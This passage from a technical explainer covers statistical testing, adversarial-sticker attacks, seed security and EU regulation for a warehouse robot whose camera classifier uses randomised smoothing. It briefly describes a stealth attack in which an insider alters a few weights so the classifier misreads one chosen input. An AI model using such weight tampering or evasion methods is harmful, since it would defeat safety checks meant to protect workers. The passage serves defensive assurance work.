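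A second scanner at chest height might remove that dependence, which work on the classifier can't do. If it detected 99 in 100 of the people the ankle-height scanner misses, the rate under a successful attack would fall to 0.0001 an hour, which is still 100 times too high. Even so, the second scanner would lower the rate more than any plausible improvement in the noise. A maker who finds this while drafting the case can still change the robot cheaply.

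### How many trials an approval needs

Let p be the share of encounters in which the camera misses the person. The chance of no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The maker looks for the p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If the true miss rate were higher than 3/n, a test of n encounters would finish without a miss less than 5% of the time. A maker who sees no misses can therefore give 3/n as an upper bound with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss, about 47,000 if the plan allows one miss, or about 63,000 if it allows two. The maker has to fix the plan in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good gives more chances to pass by luck.

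A camera that is only slightly better than its limit will usually fail the test. If its true miss rate is one person in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss. If the rate is one in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

Independent trials are hard to obtain. One encounter produces about 33 decisions, but they all involve the same person in the same light. A maker who counts 30,000 decisions as 30,000 trials has only about 900 encounters, enough to show a miss rate below 0.33%. Repeated encounters with the same person are not independent either. If 30 actors each walk past 1,000 times, the test still covers only 30 bodies and perhaps 60 sets of clothes. If the camera always misses one person in 20, there is a 21% chance that none of the 30 actors is such a person, and the test could then record no misses although the true miss rate is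 5%.

A randomised defence makes it easy to generate many slightly different test runs by replaying one recording with fresh noise, but 30,000 such replays measure only how often the noise makes the robot miss that person in that light. Replaying several hundred recordings doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the maker replays 300 recordings 100 times each, and the camera misses one person in 200 whatever the noise. There is a 22% chance that none of the recordings shows such a person, so the maker could report 30,000 runs without a miss for a camera whose miss rate is 50 times the limit.

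The maker should sample both inputs and noise draws, most simply by using 30,000 separate encounters with new noise for each. The bound then applies to the average over people and noise. Replays are still useful afterwards, because an average can hide one workstation where the robot misses the same employee on one day in ten. A tester can take the recordings with the closest votes and run each 1,000 times. If the robot never misses the person in any of a recording's runs, the noise makes it miss that person less than 0.3% of the time.

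Staging 30,000 encounters at two minutes each takes 1,000 hours, or about six months of 40-hour weeks for one robot. The maker can split the encounters among several robots and use dummies instead of people where a miss would hurt somebody. Simulation is faster, but the 3/n bound then applies to the simulator, so the maker also has to show that simulated people are as hard to recognise as real ones.

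Testing random inputs doesn't show how well a defence resists attacks, because attackers don't choose at random. If 30,000 random stickers all fail to hide a person, the maker has shown only that fewer than one random sticker in 10,000 works. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin explain this limitation in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*. In an image with n values, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction that changes the classifier's score fastest. For a linear classifier, a random change has to be about √n times as large as the best one to have the same effect. A colour image of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 values, so the factor is about 166.

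Testing with known attacks is much better, but it doesn't bound how well unknown attacks could work. Results from the attacks already tried can't be treated as a random sample that predicts the next one. Better attacks lowered DiffPure's measured accuracy by about 24 points. Bastounis and colleagues review proofs that, under certain assumptions about the data, most inputs to an accurate classifier lie close to an input that it classifies differently. They acknowledge a gap between these theorems and practical systems. Still, a maker shouldn't claim that no harmful sticker exists. It should instead state what the attackers knew, how long they worked and what they found.

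### Defences measured against safety limits

Few researchers have compared defences with the failure rates that safety standards allow. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a doctoral thesis, includes a 2023 survey that did so. Meyers and two colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, added a range of defences, and ran eight kinds of attack on 100 images each. Every defence reduced accuracy on unaltered images, and none helped against all the attacks.

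They measured failures per second of computing time. Under attack, the classifiers made roughly 0.1 errors a second on the digits and 100 on CIFAR-10. The limit they used for life-threatening failures was 10⁻⁹ a second, so the error rates were too high by about eight orders of magnitude on the digits and eleven on CIFAR-10.

The conclusion is sound, but errors per second of computing time depend on the processor, and this measure makes a slower defence look safer even if it gets the same images wrong. Meyers and colleagues noticed that most of the apparent improvement came from extra running time rather than better accuracy. Our robot makes ten decisions a second on any processor that keeps up, so its maker should count errors per hour of operation instead.

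Dividing by time doesn't remove the need to test millions of images, although the survey also presents the measure as a way to avoid doing so. If a classifier survived an attack on all 100 images, that would show only that the attack succeeds less than 3% of the time. Testing 100 images was enough to reject the bad classifier here, but approving a good one would take far more.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sets its numerical targets for a complete safety function, which can have several channels. The survey instead interprets the standards as requiring each component to meet the limit alone, which would rule out relying on the robot's scanner. Under IEC 61508, the maker can share the limit between the camera and the scanner, provided they don't fail for the same reason. Both might miss a badly lit person in black clothing, because black cloth reflects little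 of the scanner's laser light.

The survey contains little specifically about randomised defences. It included adding random noise to the classifier's output scores, which had a marginal effect, but it did not include smoothing with a vote.

Meyers's later work concentrates on time and cost. One paper in the thesis finds that attackers can often make adversarial inputs in linear time, which gives them a computing advantage over defenders. Another proposes a measure based on survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. The measure compares a model's training time with how long the model withstands attack, so that developers can reject weak designs early. The thesis also presents deckard, software for describing experiments so that other people can rerun and audit them. None of these replaces the trials above, but early rejection would save a maker six months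 of work on a hopeless design.

### Keeping the case valid in service

A tester should record the seed for each trial so that any failure can be repeated exactly. The robot in the warehouse, however, needs seeds that nobody can predict, from a secure generator that passes the noise checks described for the satellite analyst. Shipping the robot in test mode is dangerous because an attacker with another robot from the same batch would know each draw in advance. A start-up check can refuse any seed on the test list, and an inspector can check that the noise differs between two robots.

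The robot's replay logs must record the same details as the hospital's, but saving every 96-by-96 image would take about one gigabyte an hour. A sensible compromise is to keep the last ten minutes and save them permanently after a collision, an emergency stop or a long run of abstentions. The logs should contain nothing that would let someone work out future seeds.

Any change to the network, noise level, number of copies, voting rule, camera or processor means the maker has to revisit the assurance case. This includes compression, which stores the network's weights with fewer digits or removes some of them so that it runs faster. Even small changes to the weights can matter, since Bastounis and colleagues describe a result in which two perfectly accurate networks have almost identical weights but only one is robust. Compression can also help, and one of the papers in Meyers's thesis reports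 better robustness on cheap, low-precision hardware with no loss of accuracy. The maker can't tell without a test whether compression will make a network more or less robust.

The maker can run the new version on the 30,000 recorded encounters, which takes only computing time. The maker should replace some of the recordings each time, as the assessor does with hidden test images. The attacking team also has to start again, because stickers made for the old network may be poor attacks on the new one.

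Laboratory certificates belong to one exact network as well. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, found a way to reuse them after compression. The program estimates ζ, an upper limit on how often the old and new networks disagree about the same noisy copy. The new network's winning class then has a probability of at least p_A − ζ, and the certified radius is

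R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A − ζ).

If p_A was at least 0.99 and the networks disagree on at most 0.5% of copies, the radius falls from 2.33σ to 2.17σ. Estimating a small disagreement rate ζ takes fewer copies than certifying from scratch. The estimates of p_A and ζ both come from samples, so their failure probabilities add up.

Someone can also change the network deliberately. In what Bastounis and colleagues call a stealth attack, a member of an untrustworthy software team alters a few weights. The network performs as before on a large validation set but gives the attacker's chosen answer on one target input. Repeating the 30,000 encounters would probably not reveal the change. The maker should sign the approved weights cryptographically, and each robot should check the signature when it starts.

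Once the robots are working, the scanner provides evidence about the camera without extra testing. Whenever the scanner detects a person and the camera keeps outputting "clear", the software can record a possible miss for review. Fifty robots that each meet 20 people an hour produce 100,000 encounters in 100 hours. If the camera misses one person in 10,000, about ten misses are expected, and more than 18 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so a count that high is a clear warning. A lower count doesn't prove that the camera recognises people on platforms, because the people the scanner detects are also the easier ones for the camera.

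Abstentions and disagreements between runs may give an earlier warning. While a robot charges, it can classify stored images again with fresh noise. If more answers change than last month, the votes are getting closer, perhaps because of a dirty lens or a new sticker. Checking each aisle separately makes a local cause easier to find.

After three abstentions in a row, our robot slows to 0.3 metres a second, a speed at which its padded bumper can stop it without injuring anyone. It doesn't stop completely, although that would be simpler, because a stationary robot can block a fire exit, and staff who have to restart robots all day will look for a way to switch the check off. An attacker can still use a sticker to make every robot slow down in one aisle, which costs money but doesn't injure anyone.

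The maker should also decide in advance when to withdraw the robots from normal service:

- A permitted sticker hides a person, in a test or in the warehouse.
- The camera misses more than 18 of 100,000 people whom the scanner detected.
- The noise source fails its checks, or a replay doesn't match the log.
- A new layout puts more than one person in 2,000 outside the scanner's view.

Each time this happens, all the robots move at crawling speed until the maker has repaired the assurance case. The person who decides should not be the one responsible for the day's deliveries.

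### Article 15 and the machinery rules

In the EU, part of this work will become a legal duty. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain them consistently throughout their lives. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups or fail-safe plans. They must also resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including, where appropriate, through measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control adversarial inputs.

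The article sets no failure rate and doesn't mention randomised defences. The word "consistently" refers to levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so it doesn't seem to forbid a system from giving different answers for the same image. A provider would still have to show that those levels stay steady. Bastounis and colleagues argue that general, unquantified rules on AI reliability must account for proofs that some vulnerability is inevitable.

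These duties don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, set both dates. Legal 500's legal note *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (November 2026) adds that the dates are fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready. A high-risk system already on the market by its date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A maker who changed the network or its defence after that date would have to consider whether the change was significant.

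The robot follows a different legal route because it is a machine. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation to another section of the Act's Annex I, so, as the Northern Ireland Assembly explains, the high-risk requirements will apply to machines through the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP, the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the Omnibus, the added requirements must include the section of the Act that contains Article 15 and the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The maker can therefore expect duties similar to those in Article 15, but under the Machinery Regulation.

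Whether an AI system counts as a safety component depends on what its provider intends it to do. Under a recital in the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A camera that stops the robot for people has a safety function, but one that only finds the quickest route does not. Vehicles and aircraft also get their AI requirements through their own sectors' laws, and the Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, such as the tank classifier.

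### Standards and voluntary guidance

European standards are voluntary, but there is a strong incentive to follow those listed as harmonised in the EU's Official Journal. A system that meets one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it satisfies the matching legal requirement. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) notes that machine makers will be able to use the AI Act's harmonised standards in this way until machinery has its own.

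The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and that, by October 2026, only a standard on quality management was ready. The draft closest to our subject is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), prEN 18282, which covers cybersecurity. It went out for comment in May 2026, and its catalogue entry lists publication for January 2027. Its contents list includes measures against adversarial inputs, adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria, which are similar to the headings of the robot's case. The introduction states that the measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

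Neither the scope nor the contents list of prEN 18282 mentions randomised defences. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change, so somebody could argue that a visible sticker doesn't count. Its definition of model evasion doesn't limit the size of the change, so a careful maker would use that one.

The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) also went out for comment in May. The parts most relevant to the robot's performance, on robustness and accuracy, are much further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on robustness, and DIN gives the same date for accuracy. The maker will probably have to design the robot's tests before either part is finished.

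Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists ISO/IEC 24029 as published and ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series on functional safety and AI, as still in development. ISO/IEC 24029 covers assessing the robustness of neural networks. Its first part sorts the methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones, and its second explains how to use formal methods, which prove a property for a whole range of inputs. Smoothing falls between these groups because it combines a proof with sampling. ISO/IEC 24029 helps a maker describe the evidence, but it doesn't set a pass mark for a robot.

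*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published in the United States as NIST AI 100-2, gives the clearest treatment of a randomised defence. It lists randomised smoothing, adversarial training and formal verification as the three main classes of defence against adversarial inputs that have held up. It describes smoothing's guarantee as covering input changes measured by Euclidean distance. The document is voluntary, and a maker who cited it as approval for the robot would still have to show what happens when somebody puts up a sticker.
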